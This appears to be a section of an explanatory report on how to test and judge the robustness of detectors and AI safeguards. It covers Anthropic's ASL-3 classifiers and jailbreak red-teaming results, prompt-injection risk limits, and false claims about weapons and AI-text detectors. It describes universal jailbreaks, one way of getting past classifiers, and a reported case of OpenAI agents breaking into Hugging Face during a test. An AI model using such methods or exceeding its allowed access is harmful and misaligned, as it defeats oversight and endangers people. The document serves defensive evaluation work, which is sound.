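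The objection is strongest for network intrusion detectors. Many attacks in the research literature use gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change the detector's score. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an outsider can't see the gradients of a company's intrusion detector and usually can't query it either. Defending against such attacks may therefore be a waste of money. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the researchers behind the popular slogan "Real attackers don't compute gradients" had been unable to identify a real attacker who did.

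That is a reason to give gradient attacks low priority, but not to rely on static tests. Attackers may not have needed gradients because simpler methods worked. Nasr and colleagues attacked the four detectors without needing gradients, and participants in their competition succeeded despite having limited information about the defence.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) responds to developers who had tested their defence only on fixed attacks. It argues that if such tests were enough, "hundreds of papers already satisfy this goal." This is a good reply to a researcher who claims a new kind of robustness. It is less persuasive for a company whose attackers mostly copy old attacks, because a detector that stops those attacks may be all the company needs.

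Much of the disagreement arises because people ask different questions. Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. A buyer may find the second question more useful, and ratings for safes and Common Criteria levels address it. Limiting the attacker's resources in a test is reasonable if the pass criterion states the limit and real attackers face it too.

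*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives two reasons why attackers might be limited to a certain number of tries: queries to a commercial model cost money, and repeated suspicious queries may attract attention. Neither applies to an attacker who practises on a downloaded copy. A limit is also misleading if one attacker can find an attack that works and share it, because everyone else then needs only one try. For the document scanner, a limit of 150 tries might be realistic if the scanner is private and the company blocks senders after several alarms. If attackers can buy the same scanner, the company should let testers practise on it for as long as a well-funded criminal group would.

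The work involved in testing is another reason to limit the budget. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) leaves adaptive testing on the full set of cases for later because every case needs many rounds of attack against the defence. This is understandable, but a real attacker may not have the same limit.

Static tests are the right choice for some jobs. They take little effort to run and are enough to reject a bad detector because, as *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) argues, adaptive robustness is no excuse for a defence that fails against publicly available attacks. They can also show whether an update has made a detector worse. They may be adequate when attackers aren't targeting the detector, as when someone plants instructions on thousands of web pages for any AI system to read. Even then, the company needs to replace old attacks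 with newly collected ones.

Fixed conditions also make comparisons fairer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that aren't comparable. An attacker who gets 100 tries per request will usually succeed more often than one who gets a single try against the same system. *AgentSecBench* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every defence the same tasks and attack budget, and states that its test excludes adaptive attackers who use several rounds. Its results can support the claim that one defence did better than another on those tasks, but not the claim that either would withstand an attacker who studied it.

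### Which test supports which claim

*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes attackers who know the defence from attackers who revise their attempts after seeing the results. Many tests give attackers only one of these abilities, so the table lists them separately.

| Test | Claim that a good result supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless traffic at the deployed threshold | The false-alarm rate on similar traffic is below a stated bound | False alarms on other kinds of traffic |
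| Static test on attacks from the same sources as the training data | The miss rate on more attacks from those sources is below a stated bound | Misses on attacks from other sources |
| Static test on sources kept out of training | The detector recognises some unfamiliar attacks that nobody designed to evade it | Resistance to attackers who react to it |
| Attacker who sees results but doesn't know the defence, with a fixed budget | This attacker rarely succeeds within that budget | The effect of inside knowledge or more tries |
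| Attacker who knows the defence and sees results, with a fixed budget | The detector resists this kind of attacker up to the stated effort | Larger budgets, and attacks that others develop and share |
| Adaptive attackers with a large budget, including skilled people | These attackers tried hard and found no reliable way through | Whether someone with a new idea would succeed |
| The same attacks with the detector on and off | The detector itself reduces successful attacks on this system by a stated amount | Its contribution when it protects a different model |

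## Sufficiency criteria for safeguards on AI systems

A safeguard is a measure that stops people from misusing or hijacking an AI system, such as a classifier on its inputs or outputs. Tests can show how long a safeguard resisted particular attackers, but someone still has to decide how long is enough. Anthropic published an unusually detailed answer in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

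### From a threat to a criterion

Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

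The policy asked for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, without defining how robust. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) derives a more specific criterion from a description of the attacker:

1. People without expertise would need a lot of help from the model, probably dozens of answers over weeks or months.
2. The model normally refuses to give such help, so they would need a jailbreak that keeps working from one question to the next.
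3. The jailbreak must also leave the model's answers accurate and detailed, or they won't be much use.
4. The safeguards should therefore make jailbreaks of this kind hard to find, and the company should notice and repair the few that people do find.

A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that reliably defeats an AI system's safeguards across most questions in a domain. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections target universal jailbreaks that preserve the model's abilities. Anthropic said when it announced the protections that they do not aim to stop narrower jailbreaks or keep the model from revealing single, widely available facts. The ASL-3 classifiers initially covered only biological weapons.

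Anthropic considered and rejected two stricter readings of its policy, one requiring it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other requiring safeguards that always work. It reasoned that the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits, and this reasoning resembles NIST's test of what is reasonably practicable. It also noted that the policy required monitoring and quick repairs, which would make little sense if no attack could ever succeed.

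The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Anthropic acknowledges that someone could quickly get a useful plan from the model and then spend months carrying it out without further help. It considers this less likely and expects the safeguards to reduce this risk too, but with less assurance. If the premise is wrong, a jailbreak that works on only a few questions could be dangerous, and a test for universal jailbreaks alone would miss it. Outsiders can't easily check the premise, because Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models private to avoid helping attackers.

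### Monitoring, bounties, repairs and vetted users

ASL-3 had seven requirements: a description of the threats, layered controls, red-teaming (tests in which people play the attacker), rapid repair, monitoring, rules for trusted users, and equivalent protection when another company hosts the model. The red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous information. Anthropic set no minimum number of hours or pass mark. It explained that a principled threshold would depend on how well it could monitor the system and how fast it could respond to jailbreaks. A safeguard that takes 50 hours to defeat may be good enough if the company can repair it in a day, but not if the repair takes a year.

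Four measures support the real-time classifiers. The first is offline monitoring, in which slower, more powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards. This can't stop a harmful answer, but it can reveal a jailbreak that the real-time classifiers missed.

The second is a bug bounty, which paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality. Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour from the top payment. A bounty works only if it is worth more to the finder than selling the jailbreak, so the company also paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets.

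The third is rapid repair. To test it, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from past red-teaming into an earlier and a later half. It had a language model write variations on the attacks in the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false-alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one or two hours, although deploying a new classifier could take days. The test was fairly easy because both halves came from the same red-teaming exercise, and Anthropic expects some new attacks to need entirely different defences that take weeks or months to develop.

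Organisations with a legitimate need, such as some research laboratories, can apply for an exemption from the classifiers. Exemptions make false alarms less disruptive, but an attacker who steals an exempt customer's access key also avoids the classifiers. Anthropic therefore vets these customers' security and monitors how they use the model.

With these safeguards in place, Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which could mean 36 to 73 days a year. In this forecast, Anthropic was unusually frank about how much failure it was prepared to accept.

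### What the classifiers achieved

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models that screen a user's requests and the protected model's answers and block the dangerous ones. Their developers write a constitution, which is a list of prohibited, borderline and acceptable uses, and use a model to generate training examples from it.

Anthropic reports two large tests of early versions. In the first, it invited 405 people to attack the system, and none found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 combined hours. In the second, a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four answered all eight. The fastest took about 33 hours, and the four averaged 50. That average leaves out the people who never succeeded, so it understates the effort a typical participant would need. However, an attacker may not be typical, and one as good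 as the best of the 339 could succeed.

Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks tend to make the model less useful. Successful answers contained less detail on average than an unprotected model's on seven of the eight questions, and slightly more on the other. The company concedes that participants moved on as soon as they had a passing answer, which may partly explain the lower detail.

The classifiers Anthropic released were smaller than those in these tests and had to raise fewer false alarms, so they could have been easier to defeat. To check, Anthropic tested both versions on a fixed set of earlier attacks. The older system, which had survived thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1% of them, and the release version blocked 98.3%. Because the attacks were fixed, the test didn't measure how well the release version would block attackers who adapt to it.

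The first version added 23% to the compute needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes its successors. They also found that the previous generation judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss harm that is apparent only when the two are read together. Attacks that exploited this weakness usually made the model less capable, but by very different amounts. Two of them cut its score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. The team concluded that attackers could probably find others that reduced its capability less.

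Their first remedy was a classifier that reads the answer in the context of the request. It took 50% more compute to run, so they then had a lighter classifier screen everything and send only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. In the final version, the first stage is a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute. The table counts an attack as serious if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

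| System | Serious attacks found | Test queries | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and well measured. The evidence that the final version is more robust is weaker, because it rests on a single serious attack. If the final version were as vulnerable as the previous generation, the expected number of serious attacks in 198,000 queries would be 3.7, and testers would find at most one about 12% of the time. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at that level of detail.

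That result may not hold against more capable testers. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The final version refuses 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million, which is 50 times the limit suggested earlier for the document scanner. Those refusals include any real attacks. The two uses also differ, because refusing a harmless request denies a user an answer, whereas staff must check each of the scanner's alarms.

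### The policy now in force

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current version is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The ASL-3 protections remain as a minimum. The company plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with vetted access, red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence.

Anthropic has changed how it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Its old policy set out safety levels and committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly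 more likely to cause a catastrophe. Developers will probably need to show that jailbreaks can't reliably defeat the safeguards for long. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but doesn't guarantee it.

Its reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped to strengthen its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. Critics can reply that this is also a convenient reason to drop a burdensome promise. The new criterion more accurately reflects what one company can control, but it is also harder to fail, because people can easily disagree about whether an argument is strong.

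When Anthropic redeployed its model Claude Fable 5, it published a draft scale for grading individual cybersecurity jailbreaks. Like the Common Criteria's attack potential, the scale adds up scores on four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

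The first factor makes the result depend on the date. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious if no other tool could find the flaw at the time. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores zero. This is reasonable for measuring added risk, but it means a safeguard can appear to improve because dangerous capabilities have become easier to get elsewhere.

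### Five steps and a safety case

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI systems, has proposed a procedure that any developer could follow. In AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the steps are to:

1. state what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions;
2. list the safeguards, including those that block harmful behaviour, those that keep attackers out and those that keep the others working over time;
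3. gather evidence that they work, some of it from outside testers or checked by them;
4. plan regular reassessments;
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and give the reasons.

As with any pass criterion, the developer sets the requirement before seeing the results. But the five steps don't specify a threshold, so a developer could follow them all and still choose a lax one.

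In 2025, the AI Security Institute and several collaborators published an example safety case for safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how this one works. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then enters the result in an "uplift model", along with estimates of how many people might try and how much the AI system would help them. The model estimates how far that effort would deter real attackers and how much risk remains.

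The example below does such a calculation with the 50 hours from Anthropic's public challenge. It is much simpler than the institute's model, and every figure except the 50 hours is invented.

| Step | Figure | Where a developer would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to find a universal jailbreak | 50 hours | Red-teaming |
| People who attempt a serious attack each year | 100 | Threat modelling |
| Share with the skill and patience to spend 50 hours on a jailbreak | 5% | Judgement about attackers |
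| Chance that an attempt succeeds without the model | 0.1% | Threat modelling |
| Chance that it succeeds with the model's full help | 1% | Tests of the model's capabilities |
| Extra successful attacks per year | 0.045 | 100 × 5% × (1% − 0.1%) |

Without safeguards, everyone could use the model, which would lead to 0.9 extra attacks a year. The safeguards reduce this to about one every 22 years. If the developer had set a limit of 0.1 a year beforehand, the safeguards would pass.

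Suppose somebody publishes a working jailbreak that takes an hour to use instead of 50, and 80% of the attackers are willing to spend that hour. While it works, the rate is 0.72 extra attacks a year, about seven times the limit of 0.1. To stay within the limit over the whole year, the developer has to fix public jailbreaks quickly enough that they are available for no more than about 30 days in total. If they were available one day in five, the upper end of Anthropic's forecast, these invented inputs would give 0.18 extra attacks a year, which is over the limit. This doesn't show that Anthropic's own safeguards fail, because its attackers need weeks of help and would gain less from a jailbreak that disappears after a day or two.

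The 5% is the weak point. Red-teaming can measure the hours, but not how many malicious people would give up before the fiftieth hour. If the true share were 20%, the rate would be 0.18 a year even if nobody published a jailbreak. The model is still useful because it shows which guess matters and lets critics dispute it directly, but the final figure is no more reliable than that guess.

The institute doesn't expect the first risk estimate to stay accurate, so its safety case requires a continuous signal of risk after release, for instance from a bounty programme. The developer can then improve the safeguards or restrict the system when the estimate rises too high.

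### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The effort needed to jailbreak a model can vary widely. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. They had still found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

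FAR.AI measured the effort in money. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, using combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after spending about $14,200.

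The hours and dollar figures aren't interchangeable, because the institute's experts were free to invent attacks, whereas FAR.AI used known techniques and describes its standard as a minimum. The $14,200 is the price of one failed search, and someone with a new idea might succeed for less. The comparison between models is more informative because all four faced the same attacks. It shows that two developers had left open weaknesses that the other two had closed.

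The availability of other models also complicates the safety case. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so an attack takes only as much effort as getting past the weakest safeguards on any model capable enough to help. A developer's safeguards can therefore meet its own criterion while doing little to reduce the total risk.

### When prevention may never be complete

Official advice on prompt injection has moved away from attack success rates. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers prevent it by sending the commands and the data to the database separately,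 so that the database never treats the data as a command. The NCSC's reason is that a language model has no such separation. It receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next.

In December 2025, when discussing the AI agent in its web browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams aimed at people. Google's Gavish expressed a similar view about the assistant in Google's office software.

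The NCSC advises developers to assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed and to limit the consequences. Ordinary software, not another language model, should restrict the system's actions. When a model reads text from an outsider, it should have no more privileges than that outsider would. After the email assistant opens a message from a stranger, for example, it should still be able to write to the user, as a stranger could, but not search the user's files or pay an invoice from the company's account. If the remaining risk is still too high, the NCSC suggests that the task may not be suitable for a language model.

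The criterion then concerns the worst result of a successful attack. A tester can assume that the assistant obeys every planted instruction and list the actions it could take. The system passes if the company can tolerate the results of every action on the list. Adaptive attackers defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, but they can't invalidate this pass by finding a better wording, because the test already assumes that the attack succeeds. The scanner is still useful because it reduces how often the tolerable results occur.

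Limits of this kind make an assistant less useful. Many people want one so that it can read a stranger's message and act on it, for example by booking the meeting the stranger proposes. Asking the user to approve each action helps, but people who get dozens of approval requests a day stop reading them.

OpenAI has adopted similar reasoning for agents that misbehave without any attacker. In July 2026, some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now keeps models off the live internet during training and uses several layers of safeguards, so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm.

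The NCSC can rely on restricted privileges against planted instructions because those instructions do most of their harm through actions, which software can block. This approach is much harder to apply to weapons, because a dangerous answer does its harm after it has left the system, in the hands of someone the developer doesn't control. ASL-3 therefore relies on the effort an attack requires and on repairs.

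### Developers who set their own thresholds

A company that sets its own criterion can also change it. Anthropic issued four versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and May 2026, according to the policy's version history, and one of them revised the threshold for models that help to develop new biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the policy's central principle is trust, because it rests on flexible "strong arguments" and the company can change it at any time. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI observes that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

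GovAI also gives the best defence, which is that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will keep. A threshold written in 2023 could be wrong, and Anthropic publishes each change with an explanation. The policy also provides for outside experts to review Anthropic's risk reports, and a separate trust within the company's governance has the power to approve the choice of reviewers. Tests such as FAR.AI's don't depend on the developer's cooperation or its definitions.

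These replies are fairly convincing for revisions made before a model is tested. They don't cover a developer changing a threshold after seeing that its model would exceed it, which is as bad as choosing a pass criterion after seeing the results. Anthropic itself writes that outside bodies should ideally decide whether a developer's argument is adequate.

Self-reporting can also be slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers' coverage, drawing on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The company did disclose the problem, which counts in favour of its reports. But red-teaming would not have revealed it, because red-teaming measures how well a classifier works when it is running. Sufficiency criteria should therefore require regular checks that safeguards are switched on for all the traffic they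 are supposed to cover.

### Effort that doesn't last

An estimate such as 50 hours depends on who took part and what tools they had. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that the company had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the best human submissions to its bounties. Across eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers, the system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

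This greatly weakens any argument based on how long people need. If attackers had a similar system, the scarcity of the skill that made the public challenge so difficult would no longer protect anyone, and the 5% in the worked example could rise towards 100%. Anthropic says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

Developers can also use the same system to find and fix jailbreaks before release. They have some lasting advantages over attackers, including access to the classifiers' internals and no risk of account bans. Whether these advantages are enough depends on how quickly fixes reduce the supply of jailbreaks, which nobody has measured over several years. Until someone does, any figure for the effort a jailbreak takes needs an expiry date, and developers should repeat the measurement whenever better attack tools appear, as well as when they release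 a new model.

### When one success is enough

Four successes among 339 people would be an excellent result for a spam filter, but not necessarily for a safeguard against a weapon that could kill thousands. A single success by the wrong person might be a catastrophe, so a low average success rate among many harmless testers is little reassurance.

Anthropic replies that, under its threat model, one successful prompt isn't enough to build a weapon, and that an attacker who needs weeks of help has to keep the jailbreak working while bounty hunters look for the same weakness and monitors examine the conversations. There is some evidence that monitoring catches real attackers. Anthropic (2026) reports that it disrupted malicious operations in seven areas, including biological misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026. These are only the operations it noticed, so readers can't tell from them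 what share it missed.

The layers in this argument may also fail together. A jailbreak that disguises a conversation from the real-time classifier could also disguise it from the offline one. Cunningham and colleagues found that their check on the model's internal activity agreed with a separate classifier less often than two separate classifiers agreed with each other, and that combining the check with a classifier stopped more attacks. That is a good reason to mix methods, although they tested the combination on past attacks, not against people trying to defeat it.

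If a short conversation with a model could be enough to cause a disaster, fixing a broken safeguard comes too late, and the only protection is the effort needed to break it. The developer would then need to show that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, or offer the model only to people the developer has vetted. The developer should also keep the model's files private. Anthropic notes that its red-teaming requirement may be impossible to meet once a model's files are public, because anyone who has them can probably remove the safeguards. The AI Security Institute also suggests making society better able to withstand the attack, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure against hackers.

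## Overclaiming and how to word a robustness claim

Overclaiming means describing a detector as more robust than the evidence supports. A developer can do this without lying, by reporting a real test result but leaving out the test conditions.

### Four ways to claim too much

Suppose the document scanner caught 297 of 300 planted instructions in a static test. Its developer could overclaim in at least four ways.

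| Form of overclaiming | Advertisement | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Stretching the scope | "Blocks 99% of prompt injections" | The scanner caught 99% of one collection of instructions in plain text. |
| Leaving out the attacker | "Attackers can't get past it" | Nobody in the test tried to evade it. |
| Presenting no known break as proof | "Nobody has ever beaten it" | No customer has reported a miss. |
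| Letting "certified" stand for "secure" | "Certified secure" | A laboratory tested an earlier version against 14 types of instruction. |

A good result is easy to overgeneralize. *Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026) tested whether AI agents would weaken the security of software they maintained. In 30 trials, one model never removed a server's protection against future quantum computers. But in a second test, with a different kind of request, a model from the same family removed a check on software signatures in all 20 trials. Someone who saw only the first result might have called these models resistant to such requests.

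Han's study also shows why a lack of complaints can be weak evidence of security. After an agent removes the quantum protection, the server still starts, passes its tests and serves its users. The scanner's misses are just as hard to notice. The absence of a known break is better evidence if capable people have tried hard to find one and would have reported it. A developer who relies on that evidence should state who tried and for how long.

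### Why nobody can refute "this is insecure"

No finite test can prove a detector secure. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that claims of insecurity therefore cannot be refuted.

1. A system is secure if it will avoid bad outcomes in the future. People can observe a bad outcome, but they can't observe that none will ever happen.
2. An observation can therefore show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure.
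3. Suppose someone claims that a certain measure is necessary for security. To refute this, a critic would have to find a system that is secure without the measure.
4. Nobody can identify such a system by observation. If one without the measure has had no break-ins, its owner may just have been lucky so far.

Herley used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

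A new attack can justify adding a defence, but no observation can show that an old one is unnecessary, so defences tend to accumulate. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. A user with 100 accounts and reasonably strong random passwords would have to remember as much information as the first 1,362 decimal places of π. Using different passwords is one sufficient way to stop a break-in at one account from spreading to others, but people get into difficulty when they treat every sufficient measure as necessary.

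The weaker claim that a measure "improves security" is also hard to refute. Even if people who use the measure suffer as many attacks as people who don't, its supporters can reply that it is a backup that helps only when other defenses fail, that attackers currently have an easier route, or that the attack is too rare for the comparison to show anything. Any of these replies may be right. For example, if an attack affects one user in a million each year, a useful comparison might need millions of users over several years.

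The argument is about what observations can refute, so a company can still drop a defence that costs too much. It also depends on the claims having no time limit. The claim "someone will get past this scanner" can turn out false only if it includes a deadline, such as "by March".

### Claims that a test can contradict

Herley recommends stating the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. A developer could claim, for example, that when 300 new planted instructions in plain text reach the assistant, it obeys fewer of them with the scanner on than off. If the test shows no clear difference, the claim fails for those conditions.

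The conditions must be specific. If a claim concerns "a sufficiently motivated attacker", its supporters can dismiss any contrary result by saying the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

| Claim | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| "The scanner is secure" | One successful attack |
| "You aren't secure without the scanner" | Nothing |
| "The scanner can be evaded" | Nothing |
| "The scanner improves security" | Nothing, until someone names the conditions and the outcome |
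| "Version 4.2 misses fewer than 3% of instructions like those in the November test" | A clearly higher miss rate in a new test of the same kind |

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories should. On this view, a developer may narrow a claim after a successful attack, as long as they also withdraw the old one.

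### "All weapons" and no false alarms

In November 2024, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, took action against Evolv Technologies over its walk-through weapons scanners, which more than 800 schools used. The agency alleged that Evolv's advertising deceptively claimed the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

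According to the FTC, an Evolv scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022 that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the complaint as alleging that the scanners didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average settings and raised too many false alarms at higher ones. If so, Evolv promised few misses and few false alarms when no sensitivity setting delivered both.

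Evolv also advertised a test report as validation by a "fully independent third party". The complaint alleged that Evolv helped design the experiment and remove negative findings from the report. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* cites the BBC as saying that Evolv's claims that the UK government had tested and approved its technology were untrue.

On 5 December 2024, a court approved a settlement between the FTC and Evolv. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), allows Evolv to make claims about detection, false alarms or test results only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods generally accepted in their profession. The order also covers implied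 claims, such as those made through an endorsement or a product's name. Implied claims matter here because the complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, called the difference between Evolv's "weapons detection" and metal detection "solely a marketing distinction".

The order required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts, but not to refund past payments. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so the case is better evidence of what a regulator expects from a claim than of how often the scanners fail.

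### 98% accurate on the wrong kind of text

Workado sold software to detect AI-generated text. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. But the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to handle only academic text, while customers mostly submitted marketing material. In tests on non-academic text, its accuracy was about 53%.

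In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC compared this to a coin toss. That comparison is fair if the test contained equal amounts of human and AI text. Accuracy can be very misleading with other mixtures, as it would be for the document scanner because attacks are so rare.

According to the FTC complaint, students in Norway, not Workado, developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it for free. Workado's web page advertising the detector also offered a paid version that could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content", but the accuracy claim on that page didn't mention evasion.

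Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the FTC's final order against Workado to 28 August 2025. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence when it makes a claim, and must keep that evidence. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement. The proposed order would require Workado to publish a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

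The FTC required neither company to build a better detector or reach a minimum detection rate. A detector that misses half of all knives could satisfy the rule on claims if its seller said so clearly and had the evidence. Meeting that rule does not show that a school should buy the detector.

### A bomb detector that detected nothing

The ADE 651 consisted of a swivelling antenna on a plastic handle. Its seller, James McCormick, claimed it could find tiny quantities of explosives up to a kilometre away (Sutherland, 2014, *If Karachi airport used fake bomb detectors, they should have known better*). The device was a hollow box with no circuits or power source. Sutherland was part of a Cambridge team that tested it and found it performed no better than chance.

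McCormick sold more than 7,000 such devices for between $2,500 and $30,000 each, though they cost under $50 each to make. In *R v James McCormick* (2013), the sentencing judge, Hone, accepted that nobody could prove the device had caused a specific death, but concluded that it had created a false sense of security and had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries. McCormick received the maximum sentence of ten years. The device was also banned from export, but The Intercept's *This Fake Bomb Detector Is Blamed for Hundreds of Deaths* (2015) reports that it and its imitations were still in widespread use.

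McCormick's sales pitch included familiar forms of overclaiming. He told the jury that he "never had any negative results from customers", according to a court report preserved by News Sniffer. He also relied on endorsements and Chamber of Commerce stickers, according to ASIS International's *Detecting a Fake* (2013).

### How a blind test exposes a useless detector

In a blind test, the person using the detector doesn't know where the target is. In a double-blind test, nobody in contact with that person knows either, so nobody can give the answer away by accident. Testers don't need to understand how the detector is supposed to work.

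A Mexican judge ordered such a test in 2011 for the GT200, a similar device. The Mexican government had bought more than 940 of them. The army had earlier refused an offer of a scientific test, citing its contract with the seller. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís (2013), in *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector*, describe what they did:

1. Two soldiers trained to use the device inspected the room, the eight cardboard boxes and the sample, which consisted of more than 1,600 pills and four bullets. They signed a statement that the conditions were suitable.
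2. One soldier hid the sample in plain view, and the other searched for it with the GT200. The device pointed to the right box in all four trials.
3. For the blind trials, one team chose a box by tossing a coin three times, hid the sample and left. The other team then entered and searched. The teams used separate doors so that they wouldn't meet.
4. After 20 blind trials, the experimenters compared the score with the 2.5 correct boxes that guessing would produce on average.

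The soldiers found the right box three times. A useless device would do at least that well in 46% of such tests, and a device that worked half the time would do that badly or worse in about 0.1%.

In the open trials, the device was right four times out of four. The chance of doing that by luck is 1 in 4,096, so the device was clearly responding to something. The blind trials showed that it was responding to the operator, who was moving it towards the expected box, perhaps unknowingly. A sales demonstration can impress buyers for the same reason if the operator knows where the explosives are.

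The signed statement limited the excuses available afterwards. During the test, the soldiers blamed tiredness, stairs and marijuana vapour from an envelope. They also objected that the device indicated only a general area, but its manual gave an uncertainty of two metres, and they had placed the boxes about six metres apart. The soldiers swapped teams after every five trials and so learned the interim results, which was a weakness of the test. The results didn't reveal the next location, because new coin tosses decided it.

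Sandia National Laboratories in the US got a similar result when it tested a device for finding hidden people. The manufacturer's own operator was right 10 times out of 10 when he could see which of five crates a person had entered, but only 6 times out of 25 when he couldn't. Guessing would average 5 out of 25. The manufacturer advertised "no known countermeasures", but the operator suggested that the crates' sharp edges were interfering with the device.

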